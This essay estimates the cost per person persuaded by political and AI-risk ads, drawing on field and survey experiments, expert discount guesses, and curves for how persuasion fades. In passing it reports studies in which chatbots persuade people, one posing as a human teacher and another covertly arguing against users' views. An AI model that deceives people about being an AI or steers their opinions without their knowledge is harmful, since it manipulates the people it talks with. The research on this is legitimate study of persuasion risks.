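The ads cost $100,000 including production, and the targeted ZIP codes had 822,783 voters. A gain of 1.6 points would mean about 13,000 persuaded voters at less than $8 each. A gain of 0.55 points, the vaccine figure, would mean about 4,500 at $22 each. The trial's results are consistent with either gain, but also with the ads having done nothing or having lost the Democrats votes. Very large effects, such as a three-point swing, are unlikely given the results.

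Exposure to the ads was also low. The $60,000 spent on showing them was seven cents per voter, less than FLI's 11 cents per resident in North Carolina. People watched at least three seconds of an ad about 1.1 million times but watched to the end only 118,000 times, or once for every seven voters. If only full viewings persuade, the ads would have needed to persuade nearly 4% of those viewers to move the overall vote by 0.55 points.

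The researchers then combined their result with three earlier experiments on digital ads and found an average effect of 0.7 points, give or take about 0.8. One of those experiments, on ads for a German party, accounts for more than half the weight in that average. The researchers calculated that 0.7 points would imply $8.68 per vote, but they counted each person who switches sides as two votes, one taken from the opponent and one gained. The cost per persuaded person, as defined here, would be twice that, about $17.

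*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large field experiment. The researchers worked with Meta to remove all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the ads had an average of 132 in their feeds over that time. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on users' political knowledge, opinion of Donald Trump or turnout.

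This result is limited evidence about persuasion, because only 26% of the presidential ads in Facebook users' feeds aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Campaigns also showed their ads mostly to their own supporters. In addition, the experiment could have missed a small effect on votes. On a scale where a vote for Biden counts as −1 and a vote for Trump as +1, the results exclude only changes of more than 0.027, which is equivalent to about 1.4% of people switching sides.

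Spending another $1,000 on a party's online ads yielded at most 30 net votes, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute, so each net vote cost at least $33. Earlier research had estimated that television ads yielded six votes per $1,000, or about $167 per vote. Online ads could therefore be anywhere from worthless to five times as cost-effective as television ads.

### When people have to watch

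Ads may fail in the field because people ignore them. Survey experiments remove that problem by making participants watch. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments testing 49 ads on 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential race. They randomly assigned participants to watch either current campaign ads or a car insurance ad.

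The ads still had little effect, moving opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They raised the share of people planning to vote in the ad's intended direction by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants answered the questions right after seeing the ads, and almost everyone in the treatment groups remembered seeing a campaign ad, so inattention can't be the whole reason political ads have small effects.

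Large gains in some groups don't seem to be cancelling out large losses in others. Effects differed little by party, type of ad, sponsor or whether people lived in a closely contested state. An ad that tested well one week did about equally well in other weeks.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, found more variation with a much larger collection. They analysed 146 survey experiments that the testing company Swayable had run for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns. These covered 617 ads and about half a million people. The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in 2018 races below the presidential level, 1.2 points in such races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. (These are points on a 100-point scale of how likely people were to vote for the candidate, but results were similar when the researchers counted supporters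 instead.)

The ads' effects typically differed from the average effect by about half its size. If the average ad moves opinion by one point, ads that move it by half a point or a point and a half are common. At the same media price, the ad that moves opinion by a point and a half persuades each person for a third of what the half-point ad costs.

Nobody seems able to pick the better ad by looking at it. Research assistants coded the ads for tone, emotion, messenger, production quality and other traits that academics and campaign professionals consider important. Almost none of these traits predicted success consistently across different kinds of race. People who are sure that ads about AI must be gentle, or frightening, or about children may be right about this year's audience, but this is a reason to test the ads before spending millions of dollars on them.

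Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many more votes a campaign would gain by testing its ads first. They used costs typical of a US Senate race: $15,000 to produce an ad, $2.50 for each survey participant and, without testing, $200 of television advertising for each vote gained. A campaign with $1 million would gain roughly 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, which lowers the cost per vote from $200 to about $150. A campaign with $5 million would gain roughly 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it, which lowers the cost per vote to about $125. The best plan was to spend about 10% to 13% of the media budget on producing and testing alternative ads.

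These savings depend on the assumption that an ad twice as persuasive as another in a survey is also twice as persuasive on television. The researchers say nobody has tested this, and it could easily be wrong. A slow, thoughtful film might do best among people paid to watch it but worst among people who can skip it after three seconds. The average loss of persuasive effect between survey and field is also poorly known. One estimate of about $100 per person relies on a survey, described in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), in which 12 experts guessed the size of this loss.

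### Why the results differ

Some of the gap between the vaccine ads and the Florida ads comes from what the researchers measured, and the Florida effect would have looked smaller even if the ads had been equally persuasive. Athey and colleagues averaged over people who saw an ad and answered a question within two days. The Florida figure averages over every voter in the area, including those who never saw the ads, and uses votes cast up to 12 days after the ads began.

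Kalla and Broockman give party labels as a deeper reason. They argue that a message can persuade people by giving them new information or by making something they already know seem more important, and that neither works well near a general election. By then, voters have heard as much about the candidates as they care to remember, and most choose by the party label next to a name. Few voters now hold views that conflict with their party's, so an advertiser has few facts to offer that would make them desert it.

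Ballot measures, on which citizens vote directly for or against a law, carry no party label. Campaign contact moved votes on them by an average of 3.2 percentage points, about 25 times the figure for general elections. Many of those experiments tested mail about taxes, sentencing or teachers' pay, issues most voters had probably thought little about.

The survey experiments support this explanation only in part. Hewitt and colleagues found an average effect of 2.3 points in the 2018 races but 0.8 in the presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates. But in the 2016 experiments, political independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. Ads also worked at least as well during the general election as during the primaries, when voters choose among candidates of the same party and party labels can't guide their choice. Prior knowledge may therefore matter more than party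 labels, although the two are hard to separate because famous candidates usually have well-known parties.

When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points. In the few experiments where researchers measured again later, including one on television ads in Texas, the effect had disappeared. An early test can therefore make a campaign look effective even if its effect will be gone by election day.

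The evidence on concrete requests is mixed. People drove less when doctors asked them to stay at home, but they didn't become detectably more willing to get vaccinated when health organizations urged it. Perhaps ads can more readily change easy choices about the next few days, such as whether to take a long drive, than choices people have already argued about for months.

### Which case AI risk resembles

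Nobody appears to have published a field experiment on an advertisement about AI risk, so a donor has to decide which of these other cases is most similar. That choice changes the estimated cost per person persuaded by a factor of about 25. Suppose, as before, that a campaign spends 11 cents on each resident of North Carolina. Persuading one person costs about $3.40 if the effect is 3.2 points, as for ballot measures, $20 if it is 0.55 points, as for the vaccine ads, and about $87 if the campaign persuades one person in 800.

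The optimistic argument is that AI risk is a new issue and only weakly tied to a party. Many people have no settled view of whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence, and no clear party position to follow. At the Harvard talk, people who had heard only a little about the danger changed their estimates most. AI safety groups also still court both parties, as the Alliance for Secure AI did with its two ads.

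Even if this is right, 3.2 points looks too high for an ad about AI. The ballot-measure experiments used mail, phone calls and personal visits, which hold people's attention better than a video in a feed and cost far more than 11 cents. Unlike someone who sees "Hands" during a football game, the voters also had to decide something by a fixed date, on a question many of them might otherwise have skipped.

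The pessimistic argument is that AI is becoming a party issue. The $100 million effort to promote the Trump administration's pro-AI programme in the 2026 midterms could show Republicans where their party stands, and such cues make other messages less effective. People will also hear more from the other side, and Kalla and Broockman cite research in which hearing both sides of a debate often eliminated the effect of emphasizing one.

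But this is evidence about what political groups are doing, and voters may not have noticed. Most people don't rank AI among their top issues, so many probably don't know where their party stands on it. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same survey question about AI regulation widens, the results from general elections will become a better guide. A party cue could also help an advertiser who finds the right messenger, as the vaccine experiment with Trump suggests.

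For now, the vaccine ads are probably the best comparison. They were real issue ads in ordinary feeds, and the organizations behind them wanted people to accept something experts recommended. The comparison is loose, though, because vaccination was a divisive subject in the United States by 2021, while most of the people the ads reached lived elsewhere. A vaccine also protects the person who takes it, whereas supporting a law on AI brings no such immediate benefit. An effect on support somewhat below 0.55 points therefore seems a reasonable guess, which would put the North Carolina price above $20 even before any of the effect fades.

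AI safety groups could replace this guess with a measurement. When Athey and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta required a budget of at least $30,000 to run its test in the United States, a small fraction of what FLI planned to spend in each state. Groups would learn almost nothing from one test of average size, because reliably detecting an effect of 0.55 points would take about 94 of them. They could pool their results, as the vaccine researchers did, or ask Meta for a larger sample. Meta began granting more exceptions to its cap on responses after seeing an early draft of the vaccine paper.

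## From a survey experiment to a price of $100 per person

Without a field experiment on an ad about AI risk, a donor has to estimate the price of persuasion by taking an effect from a survey experiment and guessing how much of it would remain in ordinary life. In a 2025 paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla, Quan Le and three co-authors worked through the full calculation and got $100 per persuaded voter. They needed this price for ordinary campaigns to judge whether chatbots could persuade voters more cheaply. None of their messages was about AI risk.

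### The two experiments

Chen's team recruited 10,417 people through Prolific for two experiments. The first, in December 2024, had 5,150 participants and dealt with one policy, making illegal immigrants eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group watched a video on an unrelated subject, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher giving personal reasons for supporting the policy. The other two groups had a typed conversation with a chatbot that argued for the policy. In one, the chatbot said it was an AI, and in the other it posed as Nicole, a second-grade teacher from El Paso.

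Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and anyone who agreed at all counted as a supporter. The video and the chatbots each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI made no clear difference.

The three-minute video was much longer than a normal campaign ad, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with 5,267 people and real ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The ad for the tuition policy raised support by 19 points. An ad on transgender people's access to restrooms and one against a higher minimum wage each moved opinion by about 10 points. The chatbots again did about as well as the ads overall. But the team didn't question these participants again, so the $100 figure depends on the three-minute video.

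All these effects are far larger than the 0.8 to 2.3 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for candidate ads. Most people have probably not thought much about tuition rules for immigrants, which may be why a single video persuaded so many of them.

### From 5 points to $100

The calculation starts with the 5 points that remained after five weeks. Chen's team assumed that a real campaign would achieve only 1% of this, which leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the ad. At a CPM of $50, showing the ad once to 2,000 people costs $100.

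YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. By the same calculation, that campaign would persuade 21,000 of them and cost $2.1 million.

The paper calls the people persuaded "net new votes", although the study didn't measure voting. These people agreed with a statement about tuition in an online survey and otherwise wouldn't have.

The 5-point effect is itself uncertain. The paper's appendix gives larger effects for the same statement, 15.7 points immediately and 7.0 after five weeks. An effect of 7.0 points would lower the price to $71. The team also asked two related questions, and the video had smaller effects on both. After five weeks, it had moved opinion by 4.3 points on giving immigrants the same college benefits as citizens and by 3.4 points on letting them receive government help with college costs, which would give prices of $116 and $147. The main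 text's figures of 13 and 5 points may be a rough summary of all three questions, since the averages are about 11 points immediately and 5 after five weeks.

The 7.0-point estimate also has a standard error of 1.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 3.3 to 10.7 points, which corresponds to a cost from $153 down to $47 per person. About a third of the participants didn't return for the second survey, and the team had to assume that the video affected them in the same way as those who did.

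The amount of fading looks more reliable. A drop from 13 points to 5 leaves 38% of the effect, and in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a chatbot's effect remained after a month.

The price per impression is for a different kind of ad from the three-minute video that produced the effect. The $50 buys a thousand showings of a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip, and campaigns typically run ads of 30 or 60 seconds. A three-minute ad would presumably cost more to show, while a shorter one might have a less lasting effect. In the second experiment, the 43-second tuition ad moved people at least as much as the three-minute video had, which is some reassurance, but nobody knows how much of that effect remained five weeks later.

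The calculation also assumes that each person sees the ad once. If a campaign shows it to each person six times and only the first showing works, the price is $600.

### Where the 1% comes from

The 1% is the field discount. Chen's team had no measurement of it, so they asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate it, and 12 replied.

The team told these experts that a video had moved opinion on an immigration proposal by 16 points in a survey experiment. The experts then estimated how much of that effect would remain one day after someone saw the video as a non-skippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

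The team used the lowest answer. They pointed out that real campaigns often have minimal effects, citing the review by Kalla and Broockman, and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. For the second point, they cited a 2024 study, also co-written by Kalla, which found that political practitioners were poor at predicting which messages persuade the public.

Neither reason clearly justifies choosing 1%. The near-zero results in the review are for candidates in general elections. A policy on college tuition is more like a ballot measure, where campaign contact had a much larger effect. The experts were poor at picking the best message, which is a good reason to distrust their guesses, but the true figure could be above or below their median.

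The experts' estimates were also for the day after viewing, so they already include one day of fading. Chen's team applied the 1% to an effect that had faded for five weeks, and so counted the first day's fading twice. The size of this error depends on how much people forget overnight.

A low discount made more sense for the team's own question, which was how much of a threat chatbots could be. For that purpose, it is reasonable to make the most pessimistic assumption about ordinary ads and the most optimistic one about chatbots. If chatbots look unimpressive even then, there is less reason to worry about them. The team called this a bounding exercise and listed the low discount among its limitations, although they also called the resulting 0.05 points their "best guess". A donor who uses the paper's $100 figure is treating a deliberately pessimistic assumption about ads as if it were the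 middle of the range.

The assumption that only 1% of the effect survives is harsh. If it is right, 1,000 showings, which cost $50, persuade as many people as ten viewings in the survey, so the campaign pays the equivalent of $5 for each attentive viewing. Wilson's Prolific participants cost only $1.57 each, so paying people to watch the ad would be cheaper than advertising, at least until the campaign could find no more participants. At the median discount, where 14% of the effect survives, an attentive viewing costs about 36 cents and advertising is cheaper.

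### The same experiment at other prices

The $50 CPM was also the higher of two figures. Political practitioners based it on the 2024 election cycle, when campaigns were competing for the same ad space. According to Google's data, non-skippable YouTube ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand impressions.

The table gives the price per persuaded person for each combination of CPM and field discount, assuming the 5-point effect and one impression per person.

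| CPM | 1% remains (lowest expert) | 14% remains (median) | 60% remains (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (practitioners, 2024 election) | $100 | $7.14 | $1.67 |
| $8.10 (Google, upper figure) | $16.20 | $1.16 | $0.27 |
| $2.70 (Google, lower figure) | $5.40 | $0.39 | $0.09 |

The published $100 is the highest price in the table, more than a thousand times the lowest, which is 9 cents. Someone could truthfully say that either figure comes from a randomized experiment, but the random assignment supports only the 5 points. The rest of the calculation comes from a slider and a choice between two price lists.

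The discount matters more than the CPM because the discount varies sixtyfold across the table, while the CPM varies about eighteenfold. A campaign also knows its CPM in advance, so it would need only one row of the table.

For most AI safety campaigns, that row would probably lie between Google's prices and the practitioners'. When Chen's team advertised their chatbot on Facebook and Instagram in February 2025, with no national election near, they reached 14,523 accounts for $199.74, or about $14 per thousand. At that price, the estimate from the experiment is about $27 per persuaded person with the lowest discount and about $2 with the median. However, people could scroll past those ads, and the experts were guessing about ads that people had to sit through. A campaign in a contested state during an election would pay more.

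### What the chatbots cost

Chen's team tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot. First they ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. The ads drew 650 clicks but only 55 conversations in which the person typed anything, about one for every 264 accounts reached. Including five cents for running the chatbot, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5% of these people were still persuaded five weeks later, as in the experiment, the price was $74 per person persuaded.

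Next they offered people a $1 gift card. They spent $96.35 on ads and $168 on gift cards, but in 59% of the conversations the person said nothing, so the chatbot delivered only its greeting. In the other 102 conversations, the person typed at least once. Those conversations cost $2.64 each, or $53 per persuaded person. Only 73 people typed at least twice. If only their conversations count, the price rises to about $73 per persuaded person, and the gift cards saved almost nothing.

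The third way was to pay people on Prolific, which cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded person.

The chatbots therefore appear to cost between half and three-quarters as much as the ads. But the team reduced only the ads' effect, to 1% of what it had measured. Applying the experts' median discount to both gives a cost of about $7 for the ads and several hundred dollars for the chatbots.

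| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Published price per person | Price if 14% of the effect remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | about $530 |
| Meta ads and a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 | about $380 |
| Payment through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | about $340 |

The discount in the last column is too large for the chatbots. The experts were asked about a YouTube ad, which plays whether or not anyone is listening. The team counted a chatbot conversation only if the person took part, which already excluded most inattentive people. No field discount seems necessary for Prolific, because a campaign that paid people there to chat would be repeating the experiment. Some discount is needed for Meta, because people from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people from Prolific, according to the team's reading of the transcripts.

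Recruiting people through Prolific is the cheapest way to reach them, but it also reaches the fewest. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that paid all of them to chat would cost about $263,000 and persuade about 5,500. To persuade more people, an AI safety group would then have to advertise. The team estimated that showing the gift-card ad to 130 million American adults would persuade 57,000.

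*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a more general version of this argument. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. A chatbot that is 50% more persuasive than an ad will still persuade far fewer people if only one person in 264 will talk to it.

### Newer evidence

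The prices hardly change in the later version of the paper, published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that they are $48 to $75 for chatbots and still $100 for traditional methods.

The chatbots have improved since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four newer chatbots on the tuition policy in August 2025. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. These are immediate effects, and the researchers didn't estimate new prices.

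They did show how much an estimated effect can change between two groups of survey participants. A technical fault had stopped their minimum-wage ad from playing, so they took its 9.7-point effect from the earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, even though both groups came from the same website and differed only slightly on average in each characteristic. A campaign's audience would differ from Prolific users much more than these two groups differed from each other.

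*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes the closest thing to a field test, an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. Some participants got a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

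The experiment is good evidence that persuasion shrinks when people are busy with something else, as they usually are when an ad comes on, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the missing field discount. Using 1/21, or about 5%, as that discount would put the ad at $21 per person with a $50 CPM, but the two groups had different treatments. The openly persuasive chatbot made its whole case at once, while the other could argue only when the subject came up, which may have been rare.

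Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the large effects in studies haven't carried over to the real world at all. Tadepalli reasons that the effects of persuasive AI should be visible somewhere, since every campaign and intelligence agency can now use it. This is a reason to doubt any calculation that leaves out the discount, as the one for chatbots does. It is weaker evidence about whether the discount for ads is 1% or 14%, because even an effect of 0.7 points would be very hard to notice without an experiment.

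The vaccine ads provide a rough check on the experts' guesses. The timing is similar, since Meta polled people within two days of the ads and the experts were guessing about the day after. Their median guess implies that the immigration video would move 2.2% of the people who saw it as an ad, four times the vaccine ads' average of 0.55 points. The lowest guess implies 0.16 points, less than a third of that average. If the video did as well as the vaccine ads, the discount would be about 3.4%, and the price per person would be $29 at a $50 CPM or $8 at the $14 CPM that Chen's team paid on Meta.

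This check assumes that the vaccine ads would also have moved people by 16 points in a survey experiment. If the survey effect had been only 4 points, 0.55 points would be 14% of it, and the experts' median would be right.

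## How long persuasion lasts and what a lasting change costs

Someone persuaded by an ad in March may have changed back by the time a legislature votes in June, so a cost per persuaded person should state the date it applies to. The cost per person still persuaded on a later date is the initial cost divided by retention, the share of the effect that remains. If persuading one person initially costs $10 and 15% of the effect remains at the vote, the cost per person still persuaded is $10 / 0.15, or about $67.

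That is the price for a single day, but many campaigns care about opinion over a longer time. A better unit for them is the person-month of changed opinion, meaning one person holding the advertised view for one month because of the campaign. Ten people holding it for one month count the same as one person holding it for ten months. If changing one person's opinion costs $10, a person-month costs about $20 when the change lasts two weeks on average and $1 when it lasts ten months.

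A group trying to win a referendum needs to know the cost per person still persuaded on polling day, while a group that wants legislators to see steady support in repeated polls needs the cost per person-month of persuasion.

### Ads whose effects vanished within days

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomize much of its early advertising. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports on the experiment, which involved about $2 million of television and radio ads. The researchers randomly chose when the television ads started in 18 media markets and how heavily they ran. The main ad showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke of pride in the state. Every day, interviewers asked randomly chosen voters in each market whom they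 preferred, without mentioning the ads.

Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the ads ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials. The following week the effect was −0.17 points, practically zero, so most of the gain had clearly gone. A small lasting effect could have gone undetected, because there were only 18 markets and the summary gives no margins of error.

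J-PAL calculates that a week of ads at full volume cost about $3 million and would persuade 700,000 of 14 million voters, at less than $5 each. Since these voters kept their new opinion for only about a week, persuading one person for a month would cost around $19. The effect had disappeared by the day of the March primary, when Perry needed the votes, so we can't calculate a cost per persuaded voter for that day.

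Ads about issues did no better in *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves* (2021), an experiment closer to what the Future of Life Institute is doing on television. The researchers randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest groups' ads on immigration or on protecting transgender people from discrimination, and surveyed them either while the ads were running or one or three days after they stopped. Three of the ads barely moved opinion, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day. Voters did remember seeing the ads and a fact from one of them.

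AI risk is a newer subject than immigration, which may help people who advertise about it. Even so, this field experiment on televised issue ads is a reason to expect that little of the persuasion will last, unless someone measures otherwise.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) offer an explanation in *How Quickly We Forget*. Most people answer a pollster by putting together an opinion from whatever they happen to remember, and they forget an ad within days. A smaller number think about the message as they watch and adjust a lasting judgment, which can survive after they have forgotten the ad. Most of an ad's effect should therefore fade quickly, while a small part persists.

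They tested this by linking about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the ads that had run in each person's television market. Each viewing of an ad on the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence as a viewing in the previous six weeks. They didn't randomize the advertising, but they found no effect on people who said they watched no television news, which suggests that the ads were responsible. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the effects had a half-life (the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear) of only one or two days.

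Short-lived changes in opinion still affected votes. Ads shown the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much influence on the results per viewing as ads shown in the preceding six weeks.

### Conversations that lasted longer

The best-known case of lasting persuasion is an experiment published in 2016 by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also wrote the review that put the effect of general-election campaigning at zero. Canvassers in Miami talked with voters on their doorsteps for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, and asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different. Three months later, the voters' attitudes toward transgender people were still more favourable.

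A conversation like that requires far more thought than a 30-second spot, so its lasting effect fits Hill and colleagues' explanation. It also costs far more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to argue for policies in typed conversations. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, so it cost about £33. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, so each immediate change cost over £450, even without any paid waiting time between conversations. Most canvassers earn much less than £140 an hour, but they also spend time walking between houses and knocking on doors nobody answers.

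Chatbots can hold such conversations cheaply. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, British adults argued about politics with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average. A month later, 36% of the effect remained for a set of ten policy issues and 42% for a much broader set. Both figures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer to follow up. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they had chatbots compete with ordinary people, debating champions and the canvassers to change British participants' opinions. In September 2026 they invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

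| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

(These are points on a 0–100 scale of agreement, so they only roughly correspond to people persuaded.)

The AI's effect had shrunk by six-sevenths but hadn't disappeared. The humans' effect may have disappeared, or it may have lasted as well as the AI's, since 14% of 7.3 points is about one point, which is well within the interval. The researchers hadn't registered a plan for the follow-up in advance, which gives them more freedom in how to analyse it. They reasonably argue that the follow-up rules out people just trying to please them, since someone who did that in the first survey would be unlikely to give the same answer months later.

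Changes in behaviour didn't last as well. In a separate experiment, the AI raised the share of a £1 bonus that participants chose to give to Save the Children by 21.3 percentage points. About four and a half months later, participants got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI safety group that wants people to donate or phone a legislator should probably ask them right after the message.

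If a group could recruit people for such conversations at $3.68 each, as Chen's team did with ads on Meta's platforms, and the AI persuaded them as well as it did paid participants, an immediate change would cost about $29 per person persuaded. A change that lasted until the follow-up would cost $194, with a range of about $110 to $920 based on the interval around the follow-up estimate. Both figures count each point of average change on the scale as one person persuaded per 100.

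None of these retention figures transfers easily to advertising. Survey participants are paid for their attention, which seems to make persuasion last. Someone half-watching an ad during a football game is probably less likely to change their mind and, if they do, quicker to change it back. A donor who takes an effect from a survey, discounts it for field conditions and then applies the survey's retention rate may therefore still overestimate the lasting effect.

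### Two curves through the same two points

The $100 price from Chen's team depends on a video whose effect fell from 13 points to 5 in five weeks. Two measurements are too few to tell how the effect changed between them or after the second.

One possibility is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same fraction every week. The half-life is then 5 × ln 2 / ln(13/5), or about 3.6 weeks, and the effect after t weeks is

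effect = 13 × (1/2)^(t / 3.6)

Six months is about 26 weeks, or just over seven half-lives, so 0.09 points would remain if the effect kept halving at a constant rate. The effect could instead drop to 5 points in the first few weeks and then stay there. Both curves fit the two measurements exactly.

At five weeks, the cost of persuading one person is the published $100 whether the effect plateaus or decays exponentially. At six months, the experiment supports either the same $100 cost if the effect plateaus or a cost of about $5,500 if it decays exponentially.

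The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence against both a 3.6-week half-life and a 38% plateau, at least for conversations. With that half-life, the AI's 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to 0.2 points after five months and to almost nothing after ten. The follow-up measured 1.9 points, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 0.2. If 38% of the effect had lasted, about 5 points would have remained, which is above the interval's upper end of 3.3.

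The effect probably fades quickly at first and then more and more slowly. One curve with this shape is a power curve, in which the effect shrinks by the same fraction each time the elapsed time doubles. A power curve with 38% of the effect left at five weeks and 14% to 15% left at ten months has about 18% left at six months.

| Assumed curve | Effect left at six months | Price per person at six months |
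|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 0.09 points | about $5,500 |
| Power curve through the ten-month result | 2.4 points | about $210 |
| Plateau | 5 points | $100 |

The later data point in the middle row comes from conversations with a chatbot about other issues in another country, so $210 may well be too low for an ad.

Even with more data, the estimated half-life depends on the curve researchers assume. From thousands of interviews, Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect of presidential ads had a half-life of 11 days assuming exponential decay and 2 days assuming a power curve, which fitted slightly better. The two curves gave more similar estimates of how much of the effect remained after six weeks, between 5% and 10%.

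Estimates of how long persuasion lasts also depend on the survey measure. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the chatbots' effect on the average answer fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on the five-point scale after five weeks, so 57% of it remained. Measured by the number of supporters, 38% remained. If the effect decayed exponentially, about 5% would remain at six months by the first measure and less than 1% by the second.

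The price per person-month depends much less on which curve is assumed. At $100 for each person still persuaded at five weeks, each person persuaded immediately costs about $38. With exponential decay, the average change lasts 5.2 weeks, or 1.2 months, so a person-month costs $32. With the plateau, each person persuaded immediately yields 2.3 person-months in the first six months, at $17 each. The prices differ by a factor of two instead of fifty because the curves diverge most in later months, when little of the change remains under exponential decay. Over ten years, the plateau would yield 46 person-months for the same $38, and the difference would be large again.

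A donor interested in the next half-year therefore doesn't need to know exactly how the effect fades, but one who hopes to change opinion permanently does. A third survey at six months would help a lot. With about 2,000 people in each group, it could probably distinguish a remaining effect of 5 points from one of 0.1 points.

### A burst before a decision or continuous spending

If persuasion fades quickly, one strategy is to advertise just before a decision. Hill and colleagues conclude that votes in state and congressional races can be "rented in these elections but not bought", and advise candidates with little money to save it for the end. Their example is Meg Whitman, who spent $140 million against Jerry Brown's $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California. She spent most of it on summer advertising, which gave her a lead until mid-September, but Brown then began to spend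 and won easily.

Early spending can still help identify whom to persuade. In a research brief, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to find people it could persuade. Those people remained persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition.

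A burst of ads requires a known voting date. Elections and ballot measures have one, but a bill on AI can sit in committee for months. Suppose a burst persuades people at $10 each, and their opinions fade with a half-life of 3.6 weeks. A one-month delay in the vote would raise the cost per person still persuaded to $23, and a three-month delay would raise it to about $120. With ads like Perry's, a delay of one week could waste the whole budget.

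The alternative is to keep advertising, so that new persuasion replaces what fades. Once the campaign has run for a while, the number of people holding the view because of it settles at

level = people newly persuaded per month × average duration in months

To keep support for AI regulation one percentage point higher in North Carolina, a group would have to keep 110,000 of the state's 11 million residents persuaded. If each change of mind lasts 1.2 months on average, the group must persuade about 92,000 people every month. At $10 per person, that costs $920,000 a month, or $11 million a year. The Future of Life Institute's $1.2 million for the state would cover less than six weeks.

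If a change lasts only a week, the same one-point gain costs about $57 million a year. If 38% of the people persuaded never change back, the group can persuade 286,000 people once for $2.9 million and then stop. All three figures assume a price of $10 for each immediate change. That price would also have to stay the same month after month, even though the group would increasingly be showing ads to people who had already seen them and not been persuaded.

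With a half-life of 3.6 weeks, the level reaches half its final height after 3.6 weeks of steady spending and falls at the same rate when the spending stops. A group could combine the strategies by advertising a little all year and heavily before a vote, but the early advertising would be expensive. Hill and colleagues simulated a presidential candidate who ran twice as many ads as the opponent for six weeks. The extra ads added 2.9 points on election day (standard error 1.1). About half of that came from the last week and half from the five weeks before, so an ad in the last week had about five times the effect of an earlier one.

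### Repetition and later news

Repeating an ad might persuade people who ignored it the first time, or remind those it had already persuaded. A reminder costs two cents an impression, but the advertiser doesn't know who the persuaded people are. If an ad persuades 0.2% of viewers, the campaign must show the reminder to 500 people for each one it persuaded, which costs $10, the same as persuading that person in the first place. Reminders become a bargain only if the campaign can pick out likely converts, for instance by showing a second ad only to people who watched all of the first.

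There is little evidence that the effects of repeated exposure add up, although ControlAI makes an assumption about repetition in its estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as something future experiments should test. The closest test so far is an eight-week experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski, which compared covert persuasion by a chatbot with a single open conversation.

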